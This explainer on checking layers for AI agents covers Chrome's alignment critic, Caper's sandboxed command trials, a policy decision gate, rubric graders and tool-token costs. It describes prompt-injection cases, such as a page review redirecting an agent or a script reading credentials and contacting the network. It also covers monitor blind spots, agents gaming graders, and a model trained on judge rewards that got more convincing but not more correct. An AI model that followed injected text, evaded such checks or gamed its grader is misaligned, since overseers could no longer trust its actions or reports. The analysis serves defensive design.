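CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as a requirement that the agent eventually close every ticket it opens. A language model can help translate such requirements from English, but if it mistranslates one, CaMeLoT will check the program against the wrong rule. The method treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, can't be checked until the program runs.

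### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's agent in Chrome works differently, because the model that plans its actions reads web pages. Any page could contain an injection, for example in a user review or an embedded advertisement. Google trains the model to resist known attacks, but tells developers in its guidance that it is impossible to "guarantee safety inside the model itself" (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*).

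Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, announced a grader called the User Alignment Critic in December 2025. The critic is a separate model built with Gemini, and Parker credits the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt:

1. The planning model reads the shop's page and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to the cart.
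2. The critic receives metadata about the action, but not the unfiltered content of the page.
3. It judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and approves or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the critic gives the planning model feedback so that it can try another way. If this keeps happening, the planning model can return control to the user.

If a review on the page told the agent to open the user's email instead, the critic could veto that action without reading the review. Parker says the web cannot poison the critic directly. As with other graders, web content may still influence the critic indirectly, through the action the agent proposes.

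The critic's isolation also leaves it with less information. If a false review persuades the planning model to choose an overpriced shirt, adding that shirt to the cart still looks like part of the task. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that it also has a simpler job. He doesn't specify what the metadata include, so outsiders can't easily judge what the critic could detect.

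### Limits on sites, and confirmation by the user

Chrome also limits where the agent can go. Browsers already keep websites apart by origin, roughly the site's address, so that one site can't read another's data. An agent that works across sites could break that separation, particularly when the user has logged in to email or a bank. Google's design gives each task two sets of origins:

- **Read-only origins** can supply content to the agent.
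- **Read-writable origins** can also receive its clicks and typing.

For an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and orders them from a supermarket, the recipe site would be read-only and the supermarket read-writable. Chrome wouldn't show the model an advertisement embedded from a third site, because that site would be in neither set. A separate gating function, which doesn't read untrusted pages either, has to approve any new origin. If the recipe page contained an instruction to open the user's bank site, the gating function should reject it because the bank is unrelated to the shopping. An attacker could still manipulate what the agent does on the permitted sites, for example by getting it to order the wrong groceries.

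The first version tracked only the read-writable set. Chrome also applies a fixed rule to web addresses that the model writes itself, allowing only known, public ones because an address can contain private information.

The user makes some decisions directly. The agent asks before it visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read. Parker writes that before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or let the user finish the step, which leaves room for misses. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a later Google account, says more firmly that Chrome requires explicit approval before any high-stakes action. A fixed list can support that promise for the sites on it, but consequential actions on other sites first have to be recognized. Parker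 compares that task to the work of Google's other safety classifiers, which the company is still improving.

Google's two accounts give no error rates for the critic. Parker writes that automated systems continually attack the agent and that engineers use the attack success rate to guide their changes, but he doesn't give the rate. Neither he nor Berschadski reports how often the critic vetoes harmless actions. Berschadski's statement that the critic "instantly" vetoes a hijacked agent's action describes the intended behaviour, not a measured result. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries, which may expose weaknesses but doesn't measure how often the critic misses harmful actions.

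### Following the data or shielding the judge

CaMeL and the critic both withhold untrusted text from a model with an important decision to make, but they protect different decisions:

| | CaMeL | Chrome's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Model that plans the actions | Doesn't read untrusted content | Reads web pages |
| What the check examines | The call, its arguments and their origins | Metadata about the action and the user's goal |
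| How the check decides | By a written policy | By a model's judgement |
| Main weakness | Harm that the policy permits | Errors of judgement that nobody can rule out |

CaMeL and the critic could catch different problems with the request to send Bob a document. If an attacker replaced Bob's address with a plausible one at the same company, the critic might not flag it, because the user did want to email Bob a document. CaMeL could still stop the email because of where the address came from. If the planning model decided on its own to copy in everyone from the meeting, a CaMeL policy based on readers would allow it as long as they all had permission to read the document. The critic could object because the user mentioned only Bob.

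CaMeL's policies are also hard to apply in a browser. A tool called `send_email` has a clear meaning and a recipient to check, but a click is only a position on the screen, and a click at the same position could log the user in or delete an account. Foerster and colleagues left policies out of their system for this reason. They suggest first translating clicks into meaningful actions that a written policy could check.

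## Judging a command by what it does in a trial run: Caper

A shell command can be as hard to judge as a click on a screen, because its text often doesn't determine what it will do. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program looks up "clean" in the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. One project's Makefile might delete only the `build/` folder, which `make` can recreate, while another's deletes the source code and the repository's history. A checker that reads only the request and the command can't tell them apart.

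In *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues at Singapore Management University presented Caper. Caper first runs each command in a sandbox, and a grader then judges what the command did.

The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter that checked the text of commands failed because the text didn't reveal what the command would do. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command. The reports illustrate how such checks fail, but people choose which incidents to report, so the counts don't measure how often the checks fail.

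### One command, step by step

A check before an action needs to know what state the action would produce. Caper finds out by running the command:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project. The container has no network access, and Caper limits its memory and number of processes.
2. The command runs in the container under a tracer, a program that records the command's requests to the operating system, such as those to open a file or connect to a network. Caper holds back the command's output from the agent.
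3. Caper condenses the trace into a short report of effects.
4. The grader reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It allows or blocks the command, with a confidence score and a reason.
5. If the grader allows the command, Caper keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If the grader blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer alternative.

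An allowed command runs only once, because the trial becomes the real run. The run that the grader approves is therefore the same one it examined.

In one test, a user asked the agent to deploy a project to a staging folder with a compiled tool. The tool copied the files but also replaced the source code in `src/app.js` with the comment `// removed`. The grader blocked the command because the report showed this change. After the rollback, the agent copied the files itself, which completed the task without damaging the source.

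Unlike the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, Caper's grader reads tool outputs, in shortened form, so an attacker's text can reach it. The grader's prompt tells it to treat everything it reads as evidence and not to follow instructions found there, but a model may not always comply.

### What the report keeps

The trace of a single command often runs to tens of kilobytes, mostly routine events such as loading system libraries. The few that matter would be easy to miss, and some of the text comes from files that an attacker may control. Caper therefore aims for a report of at most 4 KiB and never exceeds 8 KiB. The report covers:

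- lasting changes to files, with a before-and-after comparison for small text files
- attempts to connect to a network, with their destinations
- output that the agent would receive
- reads of protected files, such as private keys, even if nothing else follows.

For output and network attempts, the report also lists relevant files that the same process had read earlier. This suggests where the data came from but doesn't prove it, since a program can read a file without using its contents in what it sends. If the output seems to contain a credential, the report gives its type but not its value.

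When a report grows too long, Caper groups files by folder and then replaces lists with counts. It always keeps a tally of the events it left out, so that the grader doesn't mistake a shortened report for a complete one.

In another test, the agent ran a script, `check-deps.py`, supposedly to check the project's dependencies. The script read `.env`, a file that often holds credentials, and tried to reach three network addresses. Caper reduced 165 KB of trace to a 3.4 KB report, and the grader blocked the command. The script hadn't changed any files, so comparing the project before and after would have shown no difference.

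### Two benchmarks

The first benchmark, from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has 716 tasks in simulated software projects. The danger in each task comes from instructions an attacker planted in the project, a dangerous shortcut available to the agent, or a requested action that is unsafe in that particular project, which contains a warning about it. For example, resetting a database can be routine on a developer's machine but disastrous in production.

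Hu and colleagues tested 13 models without a separate approver. Between 54.7% and 84.7% of runs ended in harm, excluding those in which the agent failed or refused unnecessarily. Tasks with warnings had the highest average rate of harm, at 82.5%.

Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell. They corrected rules that had counted harmless actions as harmful, such as writing a script without running it. Because they made these corrections after examining their own test runs, the changes could have favoured Caper, but Caper also had the lowest rate of harm under the original rules.

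The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, uses 13 projects adapted from Zhong and colleagues' work. In its 102 dangerous tasks, the agent is asked to run a tool that does a routine job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. The tool can be a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a safe twin in which the tool does only the routine job.

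The agent in the table below ran on the model GLM-5.3-Flash throughout. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, three of which appear here:

| Checking layer | SABER tasks harmed | SABER tasks completed safely | YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
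| Auto mode with an OpenAI model as classifier | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The six existing systems had harm rates of at least 14.8% on SABER and at least 35.3% on YoloFS-Ext. Three of them were guardrail models, which judge text against a safety policy.

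The SABER percentages cover only tasks on which every system compared received a final verdict. The published rates for each type of harm imply 580 such tasks, of which 39 ended in harm with Caper, 86 with auto mode and 114 without a checking layer. The excluded tasks don't seem to be random, because only 47 of the 84 tasks on file-system destruction remain.

Caper's advantage over auto mode on SABER also varied by type of harm. For tampering with code, the rate fell from 17.5% with auto mode to 2.6% with Caper, and for information leaks it fell from 18.5% to 4.3%. For destruction of data, it was 13.0% with auto mode and 14.3% with Caper. Evidence that a command deletes records may help less when it is hard to tell whether the user wanted them deleted.

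### What the safe twins isolate

The twins show whether a checker can distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones or simply blocks a lot. Each pair has the same request, command and project files, apart from the tool's code. If a checker's input doesn't include that code or its effects, then

P(block | dangerous) = P(block | safe twin)

because the checker has nothing on which to base a different answer. Making it stricter raises both rates together.

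Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmful commands and the same share of the corresponding commands in the harmless twins. TS-Guard, one of the guardrail models, blocked 8.8% of each. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones. When Wu and colleagues removed the effects report, the same grader blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands.

A program decided the outcomes by checking the files, so these results don't depend on a model's judgment. But 1.0% is one twin out of 102, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 5.3%.

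YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, also observes the effects of commands. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files and shows the agent a summary after each command, so that the agent can undo its mistakes. In YoloFS-Ext, the agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. With an independent grader, catching a mistake does not depend on the agent noticing it.

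However, the comparison leaves out YoloFS's last safeguard, the user's review before the changes become permanent. In Zhong and colleagues' own test of 11 tasks, the agent corrected itself in eight, and the user could still have rejected the changes in the other three. The 35.3% in the table therefore describes the files before that review, not the outcome after a careful user has inspected them.

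### Predicted and observed effects

A grader might not need a trial run if a model could work out a command's effects by reading the code. Wu and colleagues tested this by having the grader's model predict the effects. It could follow references through three levels of files, but couldn't read compiled programs. These are the results on YoloFS-Ext:

| What the grader read | Dangerous tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
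|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction prevented at least as much harm as observation, and the difference of four tasks out of 102 could be chance. The benefit of the trial run was fewer false alarms. The grader could use a prediction to identify possible harm, but seldom to establish that a command was safe. With predictions, it blocked every safe twin that used a compiled program, compared with one of 24 when it had observed effects.

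Removing the before-and-after comparison of file contents from the evidence raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%. All of the increase came from overwritten files, because a deletion is obvious from the list of changes but an overwrite may look like an ordinary edit.

Surprisingly, the grader did better with less context. When it read only the command and the observed effects, harm fell to 1.0% and it blocked no twins. The full conversation may have given it reasons to excuse the damage, which would fit Anthropic's finding that its classifier did worse when it read the agent's prose. But this benchmark favors a grader without context, because the damaged file is never one the user asked to change. In ordinary work, the grader needs to see the user's request to tell whether a deletion is part of the task.

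Seeing a command's effects in a trial run doesn't make up for a grader's poor judgement either. With a weaker model as the grader, it reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

### What the auto-mode comparison measures

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in the official Claude Code program, with its own rules and classifier prompt, but they used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier's model. The agent wasn't a Claude model either. The results therefore don't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use, and a Claude classifier might do better or worse with the same prompt.

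The comparison is more useful as a test of two kinds of check. Caper used gpt-5.6-luna, as the classifier did, and Wu and colleagues also ran Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier. On SABER, 10.0% of tasks then ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with the built-in classifier. On YoloFS-Ext, the share fell to 6.9%, compared with 62.7%. The two checks had different instructions as well as different evidence, so the trial-run report may not explain the whole difference. The YoloFS-Ext result is more likely to carry over to the real product, because a classifier can't detect a difference that its input doesn't contain, whichever model it uses.

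Wu and colleagues left out OpenAI's Auto-review because Codex's default sandbox sends it only requests to leave the workspace, and most harms in these benchmarks occur inside the workspace.

### The cost of a trial run

On SABER, the grader took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without the report. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. With about ten decisions per task, the checks would add roughly 40 seconds. Each task cost $0.019, compared with $0.006 for the agent without a checking layer. Most of the increase comes from the grader, since the total was $0.017 with the same grader and no report.

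Caper also interrupted the agent often. On SABER, it blocked 23.7% of commands, and 78.8% of tasks had at least one block. With Caper, the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks, down from 57.4% without a checking layer, and it more often stopped or asked the user before doing harm. SABER has no safe twins, so nobody knows how many of these blocks were mistakes. The 1.0% from YoloFS-Ext is not an estimate of how often Caper would interrupt ordinary work.

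### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring a snapshot brings back deleted files but can't undo the sending of a message. Caper therefore cuts off the network during the trial and reports any attempt to connect. This also blocks legitimate downloads. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing approved sites, such as those that host software libraries, because a rollback would remove anything the command downloaded. A rollback wouldn't remove information the command had sent to a site, so the choice of sites still matters.

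Another difficulty is that Caper restores only files, not running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that rolling back files alone leaves them inconsistent with the programs using them. For example, if an agent has started a test server, replacing the container after a blocked command would also stop that server.

The report describes a single run, so it can miss harm that depends on the date or on conditions outside the sandbox. Caper reviews only shell commands, so a direct file edit that does damage by itself never gets a trial run. Neither benchmark included an attacker who had adapted to Caper.

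### Calls to remote tools

When an agent cancels an order through a remote MCP server, it changes a database on another company's machine, and a snapshot of the agent's container doesn't include that database. Tools on a local server are easier to test. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a system that runs MCP tools in a sandbox and reports the data they used and the text they returned.

A remote tool can be given a trial run only if its service offers one. In the test system of *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a dry run returns a preview of a change without making it. A harness could request a preview, have a grader judge it and then send the real call. But the preview would be the server's own description of what it would do, and the data might change before the real call arrived.

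Few MCP tools seem ready for trial runs. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no confirmation step on the server. Another 8.9% have one that the model can satisfy itself, for instance by switching off a dry run that is on by default. They didn't count dry runs separately, but their results show why the harness should control that switch instead of the agent. The draft proposal *SEP-1862* wouldn't supply trial runs either, because the server would return a description of the call, not a record of its effects.

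Another approach is to delay actions that can't be undone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes local changes on a separate copy and holds outgoing messages until it has checked the task as a whole. Suppose an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon tracks how the message derives from the log and can stop it before it is sent.

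In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built those checks themselves, so the comparison doesn't measure the original products. Holding a message works only if the agent can continue without the reply. For example, an agent that needs a booking reference to plan the rest of a trip has to make the booking first.

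## Graders that send work back for revision: Decision Gate and rubric graders

When Caper blocks a command, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer route, as it can in auto mode and Auto-review. Other systems also use this kind of feedback to improve the agent's work. A grader explains what is wrong, the agent revises, and the grader judges the new version. This repeats until the work passes or the agent runs out of attempts.

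A grader that sends work back for revision can judge either a proposed action, such as cancelling a customer's booking, or a finished product, such as a report. A grader that judges finished products can't prevent side effects that occur while they are being made, but it can examine the whole product, and a mistaken rejection usually leads only to another draft.

### A gate built from fixed questions

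*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a decision gate tested mainly on customer-service agents working under a written policy. It checks only hand-offs, in which the agent gives up or transfers the customer to a person, and calls that change records.

Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into yes-or-no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and short Python functions. The airline policy in the tests produced 86 questions for six tools, of which 17 were dropped because they raised alarms too often. When the agent proposes a tool call, the Python functions check whatever can be determined from the records, such as dates and amounts. Kev, a decision model, answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to the change. It reads its input once and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing text.

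Suppose a customer wants to cancel an uninsured economy ticket bought 13 days ago. The airline allows cancellation only if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the ticket is in business class, the airline cancelled the flight, or insurance covers the reason.

1. The agent proposes the cancellation.
2. The code reads the booking record, calculates that 312 hours have passed, and finds that none of the four conditions holds.
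3. Kev answers the questions. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less. If Kev puts the chance that the customer confirmed the cancellation at 0.03, the call fails that question, but at 0.20 it passes.
4. The gate flags the call if the code found a violation or the answers don't satisfy the rule. The harness then discards the call and gives the agent the reasons.
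5. The agent tries again, perhaps by telling the customer that the ticket isn't eligible.

The gate can send back a change to a record twice and a hand-off once, then lets the next proposal through unchecked. This prevents a faulty check from trapping the agent, but an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden cancellation will succeed on the third attempt. The feedback after the second flag includes an instruction to reply to the customer instead of calling the tool, but nothing enforces it. A company that used the gate for payments would need it to refuse the third attempt.

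### Gains and costs

The authors ran the same agents with and without the gate on three benchmarks. Airline (50 tasks) and Telecom (114 tasks) are parts of τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. BFCL has 800 function-calling tasks and no written policy, so the gate used two general checks there, including one on whether the user had requested the action. Each agent attempted every task three times. These are the average changes in percentage points:

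| Benchmark | Agents | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Range across agents, all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | +5.0 | +3.0 | −4.0 to +10.0 |
| Telecom | 8 | +16.0 | +16.9 | +6.1 to +41.2 |
| BFCL | 9 | +0.5 | +3.2 | +0.1 to +9.6 |

The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 80.7% of the Telecom tasks in all three runs with the gate and 39.5% without it. However, the Telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. The change was −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

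Much of the gain on Airline came from the code. In a single run with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate was 50.0% without the gate, 57.1% with Kev's questions alone, 68.0% with the code alone and 72.0% with both. Airline has only 50 tasks, so the last two figures differ by two tasks.

An agent might also improve just because it gets a second chance. A control experiment tested this by flagging every change to a record once, whether or not the change was wrong. GPT-4.1 gained nothing in the single run and almost nothing over three. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, these flags raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%, the same gain as with the full gate, so the accuracy of the gate's verdicts may not have mattered for that agent.

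Kev costs an estimated $0.0017 or less per Airline task, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, and the agents did about equally well with either. The estimate assumes a fully used graphics processor and excludes the cost of the agent's extra work. On Telecom, revisions and longer conversations raised GPT-4.1's input from about 131,000 to 167,000 tokens per run.

### Moving the threshold

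In the simplest case, a call has to satisfy every question. Let p be the lowest probability of "yes" that Kev gives to any of them, and θ the threshold at or below which the gate flags the call:

miss rate = P(p > θ | the call is wrong)

false-positive rate = P(p ≤ θ | the call is right)

Raising θ therefore makes the gate catch more wrong calls but also flag more correct ones. The authors tested three sizes of Kev on 260 labelled Airline calls, of which 101 were wrong. The rates below combine their results for short and long inputs:

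| Judge | Threshold | Wrong calls caught | Miss rate | Correct calls flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-27B | 0.05 | 32 of 101 | 68.3% | 2 of 159 | 1.3% |
| Kev-27B | 0.06 | 33 of 101 | 67.3% | 2 of 159 | 1.3% |
| Kev-9B | 0.05 | 10 of 101 | 90.1% | 1 of 159 | 0.6% |
| Kev-9B | 0.10 | 18 of 101 | 82.2% | 2 of 159 | 1.3% |
| Kev-0.8B | 0.05 | 0 of 101 | 100% | 0 of 159 | 0% |
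| Kev-0.8B | 0.15 | 9 of 101 | 91.1% | 2 of 159 | 1.3% |

For Kev-9B, doubling the threshold caught eight more wrong calls and produced one more false alarm. The same threshold gave very different results with different judges, so a developer who replaces the judge needs to set it again. The second threshold for each judge was chosen using the labels, from values that produced no more than two false alarms, so the results don't show how quickly false alarms would rise beyond that limit.

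The largest gap was that 42 of the 101 wrong calls violated nothing the questions checked, because the questions came from the airline's policy and not from the customer's request. No threshold could fix this, and even a judge that answered every question perfectly would miss those 42 calls.

The check on hand-offs uses a looser threshold of 0.5. In a replay of 609 Telecom hand-offs, it caught 319 of 533 troubleshooting steps that the agent still needed to take, but it also required 193 of 245 steps that the task didn't need. The threshold doesn't explain the whole contrast with the booking results, because the questions also differ. A high false-positive rate is easier to accept for hand-offs because a needless troubleshooting step takes only a little of the customer's time.

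### A rubric for finished work

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, has a feature called outcomes that grades products. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, which lists the feature as a beta, it works like this:

1. The developer describes the product and supplies a rubric, a list of criteria that it must meet.
2. The agent produces a first version.
3. A grader with its own context window scores each criterion separately and explains any failure.
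4. If something fails, the agent receives the explanation and revises.
5. The loop ends when the product meets the rubric or the agent reaches the limit, which is three iterations by default and at most 20.

The loop also ends if the rubric doesn't fit the product, for instance because it contradicts the description. The service reports why the loop ended, so an application can tell whether the product passed or the attempts ran out.

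Nowicki and Bhat (2026) explain in *Outcomes* that the service starts a new grader for each round, with the same model and tools as the writer. They warn that graders approve everything by default, so a rubric has to require the grader to find evidence. If a rubric only requires a report to "cover" a subject, the grader can find a paragraph on it and approve the report without opening a source.

### One rubric, two revisions

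Nowicki and Bhat's example is a brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars in the United States. This is a shortened version of their rubric:

```text
1. Demand charges (utility fees based on peak power use):
   gives a figure in $/kW or as a share of operating costs.
2. Charging company: gives the net profit or loss from its
   latest annual or quarterly report, and cites that report.
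3. Sceptical source: cites someone who argues that the
   economics are poor.
```

The grader sent the brief back twice:

| Criterion | First draft | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand charges | Fail: no figure | Pass: $20 per kW | Pass |
| Charging company | Fail: cites a news article | Fail: cites a press release filed with the regulator | Pass: cites an annual report |
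| Sceptical source | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The whole process took just under 13 minutes. The second rejection shows the value of a precise rubric, because the press release was on the regulator's website and would have met a looser criterion.

The grader approved the brief despite two faults that its criteria covered. The rubric called for the latest report, but the brief gave the company's loss for 2024. The run took place in May 2026, by which time the company should have published newer results. The full rubric also required each quotation to support its claim, but the quotation for the loss of $126.7 million was only a table heading and didn't include the figure.

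### How much revision improves the work

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using outcomes had a success rate up to 10 points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. In Anthropic's internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or explain who judged success.

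Revision also helped in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), in which models wrote and graded projects over three rounds. Scores rose by 13 percentage points on average after the first feedback, which accounted for most of the total gain. Some of the increase came from fixing faults that had automatically reduced a project's score to zero. The grader also mattered. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the grader, 20 of 21 projects ended above their first score, whereas with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, four ended below it.

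### Judges that favour their own work

A grader that runs on the writer's model may be too lenient with it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this by taking criteria that an output had failed and counting how often a judge passed them anyway:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

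A ratio of 1 means no bias. They tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check, so opinion couldn't affect the correct answer. On a coding benchmark, the ratio was 20.15 for GPT-5, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.83 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so its ratio probably compares two small error rates. On an instruction-following test, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

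The Claude models' ratios matter most for Anthropic's feature, and they are mixed. Sonnet's was close to 1 on following instructions and slightly below 1 on medical conversations. These models are older than the ones developers now use. The risk therefore depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't assume that it is either large or absent.

Giving the grader its own context addresses a related bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action both as something the model had just done in the conversation and as new material in a fresh one. The models were often more lenient in the first case, and in one test they were five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed an injected instruction. Neither telling a model outright that the action was its own nor having it reason more made much difference. These results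 support Anthropic's decision to separate the grader's context from the writer's. But separation doesn't remove self-preference, because the judges in Pombal and colleagues' tests showed it even though they received the work as new material.

Using a different model as the grader should help more, and a panel of models also helps. A majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests but didn't eliminate it, and models from different families can still share errors. Where a program can check a criterion, it is best to run the program. The judges on the coding benchmark were estimating whether code would pass its tests, when running the tests would have shown whether it did.

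### Revision that fits the grader

A grader's explanation of what is wrong with the work also shows the writer what kinds of problems the grader detects. After enough rounds of revision, the work may pass the grader without serving the user any better.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score. In one case, the share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0% only because the agent had adopted wording the judge preferred. The agent was no better at finding defects. The paper is one engineer's field report, based mostly on small sets of legal documents.

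The gap can grow larger in training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics problems using a judge model's verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, which passed an answer only when all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. Training changes the model itself over many attempts, so it gives the model far more opportunity to learn which errors a grader accepts than three revisions of one report would.

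There is also evidence that revision can improve the work itself. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), models revised expert documents over three rounds, and the documents improved more on average when the models had a rubric. The researchers measured improvement with a separate reference rubric, so fitting the working rubric would not have been enough to score well. However, the starting documents were deliberately poor, which left plenty of room for real improvement.

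Developers have three main ways to keep a loop aimed at the task:

- **Checks by code.** In Wahi's system, a failed mechanical check overrides the model judge's approval. This works for a broken file or a sum that doesn't add up, but not for a weak argument.
- **Limits on rounds.** Wahi allows three attempts before restoring the last good version. Since most of the gain in the data science study came after the first feedback, a low limit may cost little.
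- **Separate audits.** Someone scores the final product with tests or graders that gave the writer no feedback. In Wahi's largest set, success rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for improvement and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones, which suggests that the agent had really improved.

An audit gives the strongest evidence, but only until the writer revises in response to its results. After that, the audit is another grader for the writer to satisfy.

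### Actions that a product grader can't take back

Suppose an agent must prepare a price list and email it to customers, and the rubric requires every price to match the database. If the agent sends the list before the grader finds a wrong price, the customers already have it, and a revision could make things worse by sending a second email.

The grader may also have no reason to look for the harm. If the agent deleted an old database while preparing the list, the list could still meet every criterion. Because the grader in Anthropic's service has the writer's tools, its actions need checks too. In the charger example, it opened every web page that the brief cited, and any of those pages could have contained an injected instruction.

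The developer can instead have the agent save the email as a draft, which the grader reviews as often as necessary. Before the harness sends the email, a check compares the final text and recipients with the approved version.

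## What many tools cost, and what changes when agents call them from code

Each round of grading and revision uses tokens, but an agent with many tools uses a lot of tokens before it starts work. A simple harness puts the definition of every connected tool into the model's context, then adds every tool result. Developers can reduce this token use by having the agent search for tools when it needs them. They can also let it write a program that calls the tools, though this changes what a checking layer has to judge.

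### Definitions and results

Suppose a company connects its agent to six MCP servers with ten tools each, and each tool definition is 300 tokens long. The definitions take up 6 × 10 × 300 = 18,000 tokens before the user types anything. The model receives them again on every pass through the agent loop, so over 20 passes it processes 360,000 tokens of definitions. Providers can cache unchanged text, which makes the repeats cheaper, but the definitions still take up the same space in the context window.

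The assumed 300 tokens per tool is realistic, since Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK estimates that 50 tools can use 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. Some servers use far more per tool. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes five servers whose 58 tools take about 55,000 tokens. Slack's 11 tools use 21,000 of these, almost as many as GitHub's 35 tools, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens they use.

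Models also get worse at choosing tools once 30 to 50 definitions are loaded, according to Anthropic's documentation. Similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, are especially easy to confuse. Shorter definitions would save space but could make other errors more common. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the definitions raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%.

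Tool results can use even more tokens than tool definitions. In a November 2025 post on code execution with MCP, Anthropic describes a user asking an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce sales record. The model reads the transcript as the result of one call, then writes it out again as an argument to the next. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make copying errors.

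A result also stays in the context after the agent has used it. If a task takes k passes, the definitions take D tokens, and the call on pass j returns rⱼ tokens, the model processes about

k × D + Σ rⱼ × (k − j)

tokens of definitions and results. A 5,000-token result from pass 5 of a 20-pass task therefore adds 75,000 tokens. A harness can limit the size of results, and OpenAI's Codex CLI gained a separate limit for each MCP tool in September 2026, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.152.0*. But a limit can cut off the part of a result that the agent needed.

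### Searching for tools on demand

With tool search, the harness leaves most tool definitions out of the context and gives the model a search tool and a summary of what is available. To send a Slack message, for example, the model searches for "slack message", and the harness adds the closest matches to the context. The model then calls the tool in the usual way. In the six-server example, a 500-token search tool and five definitions would together take 2,000 tokens instead of 18,000, plus the summary.

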